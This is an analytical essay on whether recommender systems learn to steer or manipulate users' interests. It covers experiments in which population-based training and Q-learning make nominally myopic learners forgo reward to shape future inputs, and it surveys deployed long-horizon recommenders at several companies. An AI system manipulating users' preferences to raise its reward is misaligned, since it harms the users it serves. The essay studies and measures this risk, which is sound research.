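Suppose each number normally has a variance of 1. A learner that always guesses zero has an average squared error of 1 on each number, or 2 in total. A learner that always guesses just above 0.5 for the second number adds about 0.25 to its error there. But from the second round on it has no error on the first number, so its total falls to about 1.25. It lowers its total by making a worse guess in each round so that the next round is easier, not by getting better at predicting.

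The other test is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Here the learner plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round and 1 less in the next. A learner that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. A learner with a discount factor of γ = 0 should ignore the next round and defect, so defecting passes the test. Despite its name, cooperation corresponds to outrage in the example of the user who liked gardening, because both give up reward now for more later.

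Plain learners passed both tests almost every time. In the prediction test, these were ordinary supervised learners. In the dilemma, they were trained with γ set to 0 using REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that makes an action more likely when a high reward follows it.

### Copying the best of many learners

The failures began when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, a method for tuning settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes a model. Many learners train side by side, each in its own copy of the environment. At regular intervals, the method replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, including everything they have learned, and then randomly changes every learner's learning rate. The learners, the rewards and γ did not change, and the method scored each learner only on the last step of the interval.

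Learners often failed both tests when populations were large and intervals were short. Large populations are more likely to contain a learner that cooperates by chance, and short intervals give the method more opportunities to copy that learner.

One reason is that the outer process works on a longer timescale than the learner. Suppose one learner cooperates throughout the interval and all the others defect. On the last step, the cooperator gets 0, because it benefits from its own previous move, and the others each get −0.5. The method then copies the cooperator, although no learner was ever given credit for future rewards.

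This can't be the whole explanation, because learners also failed when the method selected after every step. The other reason is that a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated a moment ago, so cooperation tends to occur where rewards are already high. Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five learners that all cooperate, each earning 0. One switches to defecting and earns 0.5, so the method copies it over another learner. In the next round, the new defector earns 0.5 and the original one earns −0.5. A round later, both defectors earn −0.5, while the three cooperators still earn 0. From then on, the method replaces defectors with cooperators, and within a few rounds all five are cooperating again.

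Two further experiments separated these explanations. Cooperation appeared when REINFORCE replaced population-based training as the outer process and maximized the reward summed over several steps. It disappeared when the outer process counted only one step. A longer timescale is therefore enough to cause failure.

The other experiment had no outer process. It used Q-learning with γ = 0, which estimates the average immediate reward for each action. If the previous move were a coin flip, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5, and the learner would defect. But the learner chose the action with the higher estimate nine times in ten, so it tended to repeat its previous move. Most defections therefore followed defections and earned −0.5, while most cooperations followed cooperations and earned 0. In the failing runs, this kept the two estimates close together, and the learner cooperated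 80–90% of the time.

The published plots show failure in three of five such runs, but only 10 of the full set of 30 failed. In these runs, the learner started with an invented memory of having defected and earned −0.5, and with its previous move set to cooperation. Without this kind of start, it always learned to defect. The experiment shows that setting γ to 0 doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour, but it gives little reason to expect ordinary Q-learners to fail often. The results with large populations are stronger evidence because they needed no invented memory.

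### A simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues then applied population-based training to a simulated news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, and types that are more loyal to the site arrive more often. The recommender, a small neural network, predicts which type of article the user will choose and puts one type at the top of the page. The user's interest in that type then grows a little, and their loyalty changes in proportion to how much the top article interests them. Interests and loyalty therefore shift whatever algorithm the recommender uses, so the experiment tested whether selection makes the shifts faster or larger.

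Krueger and colleagues trained 20 recommenders in parallel, each with its own users. Every ten steps, the training method replaced the least accurate recommenders with copies of the most accurate, without tuning any settings. They ran 20 trials with this selection and 20 matching trials without it. With selection, accuracy rose faster, the mix of users and their interests changed faster, and their interests changed more overall. In most cases, a single type of user dominated the site after a few hundred steps.

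The extra drift appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Below that level, selection caused less drift than training without it. A recommender may need to be fairly good at its task before the outer process can gain from its influence on users.

These results held only when the site started with a roughly even mix of simulated users and when their loyalty shifted faster than their interests. In the main experiment, the rate for loyalty was ten times the rate for interests, although the two rates act through different rules and are hard to compare. The method also selected for accuracy, so the simulation fits Russell's claim about predictable users better than his claim about users who click more. Selecting for clicks might have favoured a different audience.

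### Moving learners between environments

The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to the next copy of the environment after every step, so that it doesn't receive the delayed benefits of its own actions. With ten learners and ten copies, a learner that cooperates in copy three has moved to copy four by the time the benefit arrives, and the learner that takes its place receives the benefit instead. Cooperating then raises another learner's score, so it doesn't make the cooperator more likely to be copied by the outer process.

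In the unit tests, this reduced failures almost to the level of plain learners and stopped every Q-learner from settling on cooperation. It worked less well with only ten learners and selection after every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Context swapping did not help in the news simulation. It slowed learning when there was no selection, and with selection the users drifted about as fast and as far as before. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit this environment. The 20 sites start with identical users, but their audiences soon diverge, and the best predictions for one audience are then wrong for another. This doesn't happen with the copies of the dilemma, because the best move is the same in all of them. Real users have different tastes from the start, so context swapping would have the same problem on a real platform.

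### Retraining on a long-term measure

A recommender can also acquire a longer horizon without a population of rivals. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* describes a setup it calls common in practice. A model predicts a long-term measure, such as how much the user will watch in the rest of the session, and the recommender shows the item with the highest prediction. Each choice is greedy, and the company regularly retrains the model on the resulting logs. The paper argues that repeating this cycle amounts to policy iteration, a standard reinforcement-learning procedure, and ends at the policy a long-horizon learner would find.

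In the gardening and outrage example, suppose the recommender predicts total clicks over the rest of a ten-item session. At first it shows gardening, with enough random outrage items in the log to make its predictions accurate. Based on this log, outrage is worth showing only to users who have seen three outrage items, because they click the next one with probability 0.6. After the first retraining, the recommender shows outrage to those users for the rest of the session. A third outrage item now leads to a run of likely clicks, so after the second retraining it also shows outrage to users who have seen two. The third retraining extends this to users who have seen one, if enough of the session remains. After the fourth, every new user gets outrage from the first item.

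The argument assumes accurate predictions and users whose reactions stay the same between retrainings. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* says that good estimates are probably hard to get in practice, and that the filters and variety rules in real pipelines may weaken the effect by an unknown amount. The paper still recommends treating the longest horizon in the measure as the system's real horizon, even when engineers call the system myopic.

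### A/B tests as an outer process

Companies also choose between versions of their recommenders, mainly through A/B tests. An A/B test randomly assigns users to two or more versions, called arms, and compares the results. Users normally stay in the same arm throughout, so after two weeks each arm's score includes two weeks of that version's influence on its users, even if the version's model only predicts the next click.

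Suppose a company tests two myopic recommenders on users who like gardening. Version A predicts clicks correctly. Version B has a fault that makes it overestimate the chance of a click on outrage by 0.25. It therefore estimates 0.55 for outrage against 0.5 for gardening, so it opens with outrage and keeps showing it. After four items, version A leads by 2.0 clicks to 1.8, but after ten, version B leads by 6.9 to 5.0. A team that tested for ten items would launch version B and would probably conclude that it predicts clicks better. If users switched at random between versions before every item, as in context swapping, version A would get at least as many clicks on average, because both versions would serve the same users and A would always show the item the user was more likely to click.

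This is why Carroll, Chan and colleagues warn that retraining and tuning short-term systems might push them towards long-term manipulation, if manipulation increases profits most. The strength of this push depends on how long companies run their tests and what they measure.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Platforms with more than ten million monthly users run from 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year. These typically last between three days and three months, and at many companies most last two weeks or less. But platforms care about long-term business results, which they usually track by the quarter or the year. The workshop's standard problem was to use seven days of clicks, comments and return visits to predict how a ranking change would affect daily active users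 in six months. *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (2019) similarly describes Netflix tests that centred on customer retention, and notes that a change in retention of as little as 0.5% can matter to a business.

This process therefore has a longer horizon than the test. A team that launches whatever scores best on a short-term predictor of retention is giving credit for later engagement, which is another form of the credit premise. The credit is imprecise, though. On social media, a ranking change takes about a month to reach half its final effect on the number of daily users. If the effect grows along a simple exponential curve, a two-week test captures about 30% of the final effect.

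Measuring retention limits the shift caused by driving away users like Carol, because each departure loses the platform a daily user, whatever happens to the average click rate. Teams can still misread a short test. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) models a platform on which better recommendations always bring in more users in the long run, and finds that a one-period test can still give conflicting results for recommendation quality and the rate at which users leave. Sigerson and colleagues add that short tests over-represent very active users and can miss some occasional users completely. Measuring retention does not give similar protection against changes to users' interests.

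The long tests that companies have made public mostly show the outer process favouring better content. Facebook removed some of the quality terms from the ranking formula for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. When YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. The length of a test can therefore change which version performs better, but neither case shows that the company's tests ever selected a recommender because it steered users' interests.

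Such reversals also seem to be rare. In a Netflix analysis of 200 tests cited by Sigerson and colleagues, the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months 95% of the time. This limits how often slow changes in users can affect a launch, at least over two months. It is weaker evidence about changes that take years, and workshop participants agreed that systematic evidence on long-run effects is scarce.

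### How Google measured what users had learned

Google's advertising team isolated one such change in users, a shift in how inclined they are to click the ads on Google's search page. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) calls these shifts "ads blindness" and "ads sightedness". An ordinary long A/B test can't measure them well, because if people who see more ads click more, the extra clicks come mainly from the extra ads, and small seasonal changes in that direct effect can hide any learned change in users' behavior.

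The team therefore compared two groups that saw the same new version of the ads. One group stayed on it throughout the study, usually about three months. The team picked the other anew each day from people who otherwise saw the old version. Both groups saw the same thing on a given day, so any difference in their clicking had to come from what they had seen before. Daily reshuffling works like a slow form of context swapping, but here the aim was to measure the influence on users. To check further, the team could put both groups back on the same version at the end of a study and look for any remaining difference.

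Across ten changes to Google's ads system, users' willingness to click gradually rose or fell towards a new level, depending on the quality of the ads they had been seeing. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, conclude that relevant ads and good landing pages teach people to pay attention to ads, while poor ones teach them to ignore ads. Google then built a model that predicts these long-term effects from short-term measurements and used it to judge later experiments. The company gave ad quality more weight in its auctions, and over two years it cut the number of ads on mobile search by about half, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business.

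This is direct evidence that a company's system changed how likely its users were to click, and that the company then included the change in its measure of success. However, the case concerns ads, and users learned something close to an accurate belief about whether the ads were worth their time. The people who designed the measure also knew what it would reward. But the measure would also have rewarded a change that made people click more for a worse reason.

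### How far the comparison with population-based training goes

Krueger and colleagues needed many learners and frequent selection to produce failures reliably. Their populations ran from 10 to 1,000, and their news simulation applied selection every ten recommendations. An A/B test usually compares a few versions over days or weeks. Population-based training copies everything a successful learner has learned, while most tuning methods can change only a learner's settings. A/B tests mostly fall between the two. Testing a new learning rate affects the policy indirectly, but testing whether a comment should count ten times as much as a like directly changes what users see.

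Each learner in a population also keeps its own environment, so a cooperator keeps benefiting from its earlier moves. When an A/B test ends, however, the company gives everyone the winning version, and the users who were changed during the test mix with the rest. The next test starts with the same mix of users in every arm, so an arm gets credit only for changes it causes during that test.

According to Sigerson and colleagues, people weigh test results alongside other inputs when deciding on a launch. Decision-makers want to know why a measure moved, and they distrust complicated predictors that nobody can explain. This scrutiny should catch some strange results, but a rise in return visits is easy to explain as people liking the product. Workshop participants also described teams gaming their own measures. A team might learn that users who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60,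 and then send everyone a notification every seven days, which raises day-7 activity but not day-60 activity.

AI agents are now taking over parts of this process. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents at YouTube that propose changes to a ranking model, including new definitions of its reward. One agent runs every five minutes to suggest candidates and score them on stored data. Another decides once a day which candidates to test on live users and which tests to stop, aiming to raise the company's main long-term measures. The ranking model isn't myopic, since it already estimates long-term value, but the same agents could tune one that is. *AgentX* (2026) reports a similar industrial system that measures success by live A/B results and doesn't depend on people to connect the steps.

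These systems remove much of the limit on the number of candidates and some of the human judgement, but they don't make users respond faster. Wang and colleagues put the delay in feedback at days or weeks, and *RecHarness* (2026) describes each trial of an agent's edit as costly and noisy, with a low success rate. The YouTube agents also work under fixed limits, such as an instruction not to let a particular measure rise by more than 1%. Such a limit wouldn't stop a candidate that was changing users' interests unless the company measured those interests.

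## What deployed recommenders are trained to maximize

Testing and retraining can give a myopic recommender some credit for later engagement, but several companies also build that credit into training. Whether a system meets the credit premise depends on which behaviour earns a reward and how long after the recommendation that behaviour still counts. In the few large systems for which companies have published these details, the rewarded behaviour ranges from a single response to two months of listening. The label "reinforcement learning" does not reliably indicate where a system falls in that range.

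### Ranking by the next response

Recommenders usually rank items by a weighted sum of predicted responses, mainly what the user does with the item itself. Arvind Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute gives his best understanding of what each platform counts. Facebook combined likes, reactions, reshares and comments into a measure it called "meaningful social interactions", and Twitter did something similar. YouTube ranked videos by expected watch time, after dropping click rate in 2012 because it encouraged misleading thumbnails. TikTok seemed to combine likes, comments and play time, with a strong preference for videos that people watch to the end. The feed code that X published in 2026 also uses a weighted sum of predicted responses.

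These measures have nearly the same horizon. If a video's score is its expected watch time, the score includes the minutes someone spends watching that video but not the minutes they spend on the next one.

Longer-term aims enter the score mostly through human judgement. Facebook's formula, for instance, adjusted each post's score for how close the user was to the person who posted it. In principle, the prediction models could have learned from the data how much each user liked seeing friends' posts. Narayanan interprets the adjustment as a deliberate choice to give up short-term engagement for long-term satisfaction, which the algorithm could not measure.

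The choice of weights can also make a recommender optimize for longer-term outcomes. Thorburn and colleagues report that some companies, including Google and LinkedIn, have used algorithms to choose weights that maximize one overriding measure, such as retention. If raising the weight on comments from 10 to 15 brings more people back next month, the algorithm keeps the higher weight, even though each prediction in the formula is still about one post. A few weights shared by all users leave little room for a plan to change a particular user. Facebook has also personalized its weights, which leaves more room.

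Myopic methods are still the usual starting point. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2024) describes them as pervasive in the industry. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about the widely used models that pick candidates from a large catalogue. Companies typically train these models to predict the next item a user will interact with.

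### YouTube and Facebook before 2020

By 2018, YouTube was using reinforcement learning to pick candidate recommendations from millions of videos (Chen, Beutel et al., 2018, *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*). The reward came from signals such as clicks and watch time. The system credited each recommendation with the reward for the user's response to it, plus discounted rewards for the responses that followed.

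Suppose someone watches three recommended videos in a row, for 4, 10 and 6 minutes, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The first video gets credit for 4 + 9 + 4.9 = 17.9 minutes, the second for 15.4 and the third for 6. A myopic system would credit the first video with only 4 minutes and rank it last.

The 17.9 minutes depend on what the user saw after the first video, and in YouTube's logs several earlier recommenders, many of them outside the team's control, had chosen that. To correct for this, training weighted each logged choice by the new policy's probability of making it, divided by the old systems' probability. An exact correction would also multiply in the corresponding ratio for every later choice, but a product of so many ratios can be enormous or tiny, which makes learning unstable. Chen and colleagues therefore kept only the ratio for the current choice.

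As a result, a video's credit reflects the engagement it led to when older systems chose the next videos. Steering would get full credit only after the new system's own follow-up recommendations had entered the logs. Matveev and colleagues keep several of the ratios instead of one, and estimate that this increases total reward over a session. Keeping more ratios also makes the credit better suited to strategies that take several steps.

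Ie and colleagues tested their method, SlateQ, on the YouTube homepage in 2019, with a horizon of one session. According to Maystre and colleagues, a session began when the user clicked a video on the home screen and ended when they returned there or closed the app. Ie's team trained the videos' long-run scores with SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that values each choice assuming the current policy will make the later ones. They reported significantly more engagement than with myopic recommendations. They also warned that very long horizons, such as a customer's lifetime, are often a problem for any reinforcement-learning method.

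By 2022, YouTube researchers had described another reinforcement learner for picking candidates, this one using an actor-critic method. The YouTube ranking model that AI agents now help tune also estimates long-term value.

Facebook used a longer horizon for a narrower decision, whether to send someone a notification. *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes the platform Facebook built for this kind of training. The older notification system used supervised models to predict whether the person would click, and sent the notifications with the highest scores. It did not account for effects that appeared long after the notification, or for what the person would have done without it.

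The replacement was a deep Q-network with two actions, send and drop. Its reward increased with the person's interactions and activity on Facebook and decreased with each notification sent. It sent a notification only if the estimated value of sending, Q(send), was far enough above the estimated value of dropping, Q(drop). Suppose one user opens the app every evening and taps 30% of notifications, while another has almost stopped visiting and taps 10%. A click model would favour notifying the first user, but the Q-network might favour the second because the first would have visited anyway.

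In a live test, the new system performed as well as the old one at first, then outperformed it as it retrained each day on data from its own decisions. Gauci and colleagues call the improvement significant but give no figure. They also used several weeks of data to train a similar model for people who run Facebook pages, and it raised daily, weekly and monthly measures.

Horizon also includes a tool that checks whether a problem is worth treating as reinforcement learning. One check looks for a recorded user feature that depends on the system's actions and predicts the reward. If no feature predicts the reward, engineers can use a bandit method instead. This check resembles the path test for an instrumental control incentive, but it uses the recorded state rather than the hidden user state θ. Facebook's engineers looked for such a path because it gave them a reason to use reinforcement learning.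 If the recorded features track a person's interests, the path may run through those interests.

### Spotify's listening habits

Spotify's podcast recommender is designed to increase listening over a much longer horizon, 60 days. By 2024 it was serving hundreds of millions of people.

The effect of one recommendation over two months is very hard to measure. Maystre and colleagues compare this to measuring how a single unhealthy meal affects someone's lifetime health. To make the problem manageable, they assumed that a recommendation matters in the long run mainly because it helps someone form a habit of listening to that podcast. An existing model predicts whether the person will listen now. Other models estimate how listening now would change the person's history with the podcast, and how much that change would increase their later listening to it. In offline experiments, this approach needed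 up to 120,000 times less data than a generic reinforcement learner.

Their central finding is that the podcasts people are most likely to try are often not the ones they keep listening to. For example, suppose Spotify can show 1,000 people either podcast A, which 100 would try and 5 would keep listening to, or podcast B, which 60 would try and 18 would keep listening to. A myopic recommender, which maximizes immediate tries, would choose A, and one that maximizes listening over 60 days would choose B.

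In one A/B test, affected users spent 81% more time listening to recommended content over 60 days. This figure covers only recommended listening, so total listening will have risen by much less. A larger test also found significant improvements across the whole app.

Spotify's recommender satisfies the credit premise more explicitly than any other system here, since it gives a recommendation credit for changing the listener's habits. Most such changes probably resemble the woodworking channel, where the user finds something they turn out to like. If a political podcast makes its listeners more partisan, though, the recommendation gets credit only for the extra time they spend on that podcast, not for their new interest in other partisan podcasts. The strategy in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation would therefore earn no credit, because it used right-wing posts to increase clicks on left-wing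 ones, but recommending a podcast that made people want more of that same podcast still would.

### Short video and virtual gifts

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, has applied a similar idea to relationships between viewers and creators. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems*, trained separate Q-networks on viewers' clicks, substantial views, follows and virtual gifts to creators. The networks set a weight that raises or lowers each candidate video's existing ranking score.

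Each step in this system is one interaction between the same viewer and creator, so steps may be weeks apart. The company could link one interaction to the next in its stored histories only 47% of the time, so it trained another model to predict the viewer's next recorded state, which let it use every interaction in training. A discount factor of 0.9 worked best offline. The discount applies per interaction, not per request, so ten steps could cover months for an occasional viewer.

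From July to October 2024, the company tested the system on live streams in its Kwai app, with more than 20 million people in the treatment group. This version optimized for follows and gifts, and it raised revenue by 38.64% (95% confidence interval about 13% to 60%). On Kuaishou's short-video feed, where the system optimized for watch time, watch time rose by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%. A 0.02% gain in retention counts as large at Kuaishou's scale. The revenue gain on live streams was much larger partly because gifts are rare. Only about 0.01% of training examples included one, so a small change in how many viewers give can change revenue a great deal.

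Other work on short video has applied reinforcement learning to the weights in the ordinary ranking formula. Li and colleagues cite a 2023 system by Qingpeng Cai and others that adjusted the weight on each predicted response to improve long-term rewards such as retention. In this design, the models that predict likes and views could still predict only immediate responses, because the component that combines their predictions is the one optimized for long-term reward.

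### Pinterest's supervised predictions

Pinterest extended its recommender's optimization horizon without using reinforcement learning. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, first looked for behaviour within a session that predicts whether people come back. They studied people who used Pinterest at most one day a week, about 4% of whom then used it at least three days in each of the next two weeks. Saving posts and exploring a topic in depth predicted this change, but skimming many topics did not once the team accounted for how much each person saw.

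The team then trained the ranking model to predict this behaviour. For each recommendation in the log, the pipeline adds up what the same person did later that day, such as saves, downloads and screenshots, until the end of the session, counting later actions less. The model learns to predict this total alongside immediate responses, and the prediction becomes another term in the weighted sum. A separate search chooses weights intended to improve retention while leaving immediate engagement unchanged.

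Adding the prediction for downloads and screenshots to Pinterest's home feed increased sessions with a meaningful action by 0.36%, and weekly users rose by about 0.1% in tests of this reward. Pinterest has since extended the method to search, notifications and the related posts page. In tests on those three, the comparison models predicted only immediate engagement, so Pinterest had been ranking myopically there.

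Wang and colleagues at Pinterest acknowledge that the evidence linking longer sessions to returning sooner is observational. People who are about to become regular users may explore more for some other reason, such as planning a wedding. The live tests are better evidence that the new rewards work, but they don't show that longer sessions cause people to return sooner.

One reward is for engagement with posts outside a user's existing interests. Pinterest groups each person's past activity into clusters of interests and treats a post as new if it isn't similar to any of them. Engagement with a new post counts double in training. This increased the share of weekly users who were active in two or more areas by 0.18%. The reward is for an immediate response, so this part of the system is myopic, but Pinterest chose it because it expects broader interests to keep people coming back.

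These gains, at Pinterest and elsewhere, show that crediting recommendations for later engagement changed what people saw and increased each company's metric. They are not evidence of steering, because better matching of existing tastes could account for all of them.

### Reinforcement learning without a long horizon

Some recommenders make a sequence of choices to answer a single request, so the sequence that reinforcement learning optimizes can fall within one request rather than extend over a user's life.

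This is common among generative recommenders, which build a list of items piece by piece, much as a language model writes a sentence. In OneRec, another Kuaishou system, for example, the generator first undergoes supervised training. It then produces items, a ranking model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Matveev and colleagues argue that OneRec and a similar system called OxygenREC thereby learn to agree with the ranking model and do not optimize long-term reward. They also argue that the reinforcement learning in OneRec-Think, a version that reasons in text, mostly trains it to predict the user's next interaction.

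In the causal diagram, all the steps of such a system happen within one recommendation. The user sees nothing until the list is finished, so their state θ can't change between the first item and the last, and the diagram has no path from the list through a changed user to the reward. This conclusion depends on the ranking model. If the company replaced it with one that predicted next month's visits, the generator would have a long horizon without any change to its own algorithm.

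A system can also gain a longer horizon after training. Matveev and colleagues trained a music recommender on logs of listening sessions, with a reward of 1 for a like and up to 0.1 for the share of the track played. They also trained a model of how listeners respond. Before each recommendation, the system can use that model to simulate several continuations of the session and choose the track with the highest predicted total reward. More simulation raised the predicted total without further training of the recommender. The test was offline, and the same user model guided the choices and predicted the rewards, so live listeners might respond less favorably.

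The table compares the main systems by what they give credit for and over what period.

| System | What earns credit | Horizon | What learns | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical feed ranking | likes, comments, watch time and similar | the response to one item | supervised predictions, combined by weights | the usual baseline |
| YouTube candidates (2018) | clicks and watch time | later videos, discounted | the candidate stage, by reinforcement learning | improvement in live tests |
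| YouTube homepage, SlateQ (2019) | engagement | one session | item scores, by reinforcement learning | significant gain in engagement |
| Facebook notifications (2018) | activity, minus a penalty for each notification | later activity, discounted | the choice to send or drop, by reinforcement learning | significant gain, no figure |
| Spotify podcasts (2024) | listening to the recommended podcast | 60 days | predictions of habits, added to existing models | 81% more recommended listening among affected users |
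| Kuaishou and Kwai (tested in 2024) | views, follows and gifts | repeated contact with one creator | a weight on the ranking score, by reinforcement learning | +0.131% watch time; +38.64% live-stream revenue |
| Pinterest (2026) | saves, downloads and similar actions | the rest of the session | extra supervised predictions in the ranking model | +0.36% sessions with a meaningful action |
| OneRec | the ranking model's score | one request | the list generator, by reinforcement learning | closer agreement with the ranking model |

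Spotify's system is difficult to place under either label. Its developers analyse it as reinforcement learning because it estimates a Q-function and uses it to improve the existing policy. But the estimates come from models that, much like Pinterest's, predict user behaviour, in this case what people will listen to. For the credit premise, how far ahead the models predict matters more than what the method is called.

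### How much the future counts

Even a system that adds up future rewards may give them very little weight. Kasirzadeh and Evans set the discount factor, γ, to 0.999 in their simulation. Their Q-learning agent imitates earlier deep Q-learning systems, including a news recommender that Guanjie Zheng and others described in 2018. According to Maystre and colleagues, that recommender used a discount factor of 0.4, and a 2019 system for product feeds used 0.9. Matveev and colleagues also use 0.9 for music sessions.

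The table shows how much difference this makes. The last column is for the strong-left user in the simulation, with the polarization factor at its mean of 1.055, and assumes that the recommender already knows the user's tastes and has thirty posts to show. Showing one right-wing post first loses 0.3 expected clicks.

| γ | Weight of a click ten steps away | Weight of all later clicks together, if the user never leaves | Later clicks gained from one right-wing post, after discounting |
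|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.0001 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 9 | 0.19 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 999 | 0.63 |

The later gain exceeds the 0.3 clicks lost only in the last row. At a discount factor of 0.9, showing more right-wing posts doesn't help either, because each one delays the gain. So a recommender with the discount factor of either earlier system would maximize its reward by leaving this user's politics unchanged, even though it counts future rewards and the diagram contains a path by which it could change them.

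The result depends on how much each item changes the user. In the gardening and outrage example, where that effect is much larger, recommending outrage yields a higher discounted return once the discount factor γ exceeds about 0.71, so a recommender with γ = 0.9 would steer that user. The result also depends on what counts as a step. With a discount factor of 0.9 per video, almost all the weight falls within a single visit, but with 0.9 per contact with a creator, it may be spread over months.

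### Is tampering learnable in nearly all of them?

Kasirzadeh and Evans conclude that practically all leading reinforcement-learning recommenders can learn user tampering. They based their model mainly on the designs in Afsar, Crump and Far's survey, which covers more than a hundred conference and workshop papers. The survey is therefore a good guide to research, but Maystre and colleagues point out that many obstacles can keep such methods out of real products.

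Kasirzadeh and Evans cite two Facebook projects as evidence that social media platforms had begun to use reinforcement learning. One is Horizon, whose published uses at Facebook were notifications and the streaming quality of 360-degree video. The other, judging by its title, controlled how often Facebook delivered a product to people. A notification system might change how often someone opens the app, but it can't polarize them by choosing which political posts to show them.

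The claim holds up fairly well for recommenders with a long horizon. In YouTube's 2018 system, SlateQ, Spotify's podcast recommender and Kuaishou's recommender, a recommendation can affect later reward through its effect on the user. Definition 1 also requires that some change in the user would increase the reward. Spotify's system clearly meets this condition if listening habits are part of the user state, because it is designed to create them. Kuaishou's meets it too if becoming a creator's loyal follower counts as a change in interests. Neither case shows whether changing a user's opinions would increase the reward.

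The claim fails for generators such as OneRec that use reinforcement learning within a single request. It also leaves out systems that raise the same concern without reinforcement learning. Pinterest's ranking model, for example, gives a recommendation credit for what people do later in the session, but Definition 1 covers only recommenders "based on" reinforcement learning.

Kasirzadeh and Evans propose, as a safer direction, combining several models and using reinforcement learning only in those that represent other interests, such as those of creators or society. The model that represents the user would not use it, which they expect to prevent learnable tampering. But a supervised model like Pinterest's would satisfy this rule and still give credit for later engagement, so the rule would have to limit the horizon of the user's model, whatever method trains it.

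Several large companies now use recommenders, often as one part of a larger pipeline, that give credit for later engagement, which makes user tampering possible. These recommenders are probably still a minority, since their developers often describe myopic ranking as the norm.

### What companies do not disclose

Narayanan finds large platforms fairly open about how their recommenders work, at least at academic and industry conferences, but less open about the details that matter to users. When he wrote his essay, he knew of only two published studies by major platform companies on the effects of their algorithms.

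The papers on long-horizon systems also explain the training method at length and report results as engagement. Li and colleagues at Kuaishou measure "user satisfaction" by session length, watch time and click rate, and Chen and colleagues give clicks and watch time as examples of satisfaction metrics. These numbers would rise whether the system served people's existing interests or changed them. Pinterest's measure of new interests comes closest to recording a preference shift, but it records what people save rather than measuring their preferences directly.

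Each paper also covers only one component, so it is hard to tell how much of a person's feed depends on it. A long-horizon candidate stage may pass its suggestions to a myopic ranking stage that discards most of them, or the reverse. Companies have little reason to write about systems that failed their tests, although Pinterest's researchers describe one failure. Their first penalty for posts that people open and quickly close improved overall home-feed results, but over a longer period they measured worse retention among occasional users.

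Public accounts also go out of date quickly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still describes Facebook's Horizon as the clearest public account of the infrastructure that a live reinforcement-learning system needs. That account covers how Facebook chose notifications in 2018, so it is weak evidence about what the company does now.

X's published ranking code shows that the system adds up predicted responses to a post. To work out the system's effective horizon, a reader would also need to know how the company set the weights, which long-term measure it tried to improve, and how long it ran its tests. A company could publish all three without revealing its models or its users' data.

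## Whether a deployed recommender could learn to steer its users

Some deployed recommenders give credit for later engagement, so they meet the credit premise. The other three premises are harder to check because they concern what happens to people and what a learner extracts from its data. Outside researchers have fairly good evidence on influence, much less on payoff, and almost none on discovery.

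### The objection from noise

Freitas-Groff objected in 2021 that noise, and the gain from showing people what they already like, would swamp anything a recommender gained by changing them. In one reply, Ozzie Gooen pointed to stories of people transformed by cable news, and suggested that a recommender that sends viewers to such channels would change them too. Freitas-Groff answered that news changes people through prolonged exposure, so a recommender would have to show someone a great many videos to get the same effect, and the clicks on those videos would affect its reward far more than any later change in the person.

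That answer compares the wrong quantities. Every recommendation earns some clicks right away, so steering loses only the difference in expected immediate clicks between the steering post and the best alternative. By the rough estimate derived earlier from Bail and colleagues' Twitter experiment, one post adds 0.00005 to the chance of a click on each later post, or 0.05 clicks over the next 1,000 posts. A recommender that counts all 1,000 equally should reject a steering post that loses 0.3 clicks now but accept one that loses 0.01. Gaps this small are probably common, because the pipeline has already narrowed millions of posts to a few hundred that the user may like. With a discount factor of 0.9 per post, however, the later gain shrinks to 0.00045 clicks, so the recommender should steer only when the two posts are almost exactly tied.

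Another commenter, reallyeli, preferred a simpler explanation than Russell's, in which a click-maximizing algorithm shows people extreme political content because they click on it, and this makes them more extreme. Freitas-Groff also couldn't see why Russell rejected this. Sam Clarke objected that whether a model radicalizes people "intentionally" doesn't matter if changing them is a good way to do well in training. Reallyeli then proposed dropping the word "intentionally" and asking whether the best explanation of why training selected this model involves changing users' preferences. This is close to what Definition 2 is meant to capture.

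Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, read the most popular arguments against recommenders at about the same time and found them unconvincing. He thought nobody knew whether recommenders were a major problem. When someone replied that companies have an incentive to spend billions on reinforcement learners that keep people on their platforms, he agreed that this was a reason to investigate, but not a reason to be confident. He thought even medium-quality data should outweigh such reasoning, and the data he had seen did not support the worry. He was also reluctant to defer to specialists, since he suspected that many had entered the field because of the same arguments.

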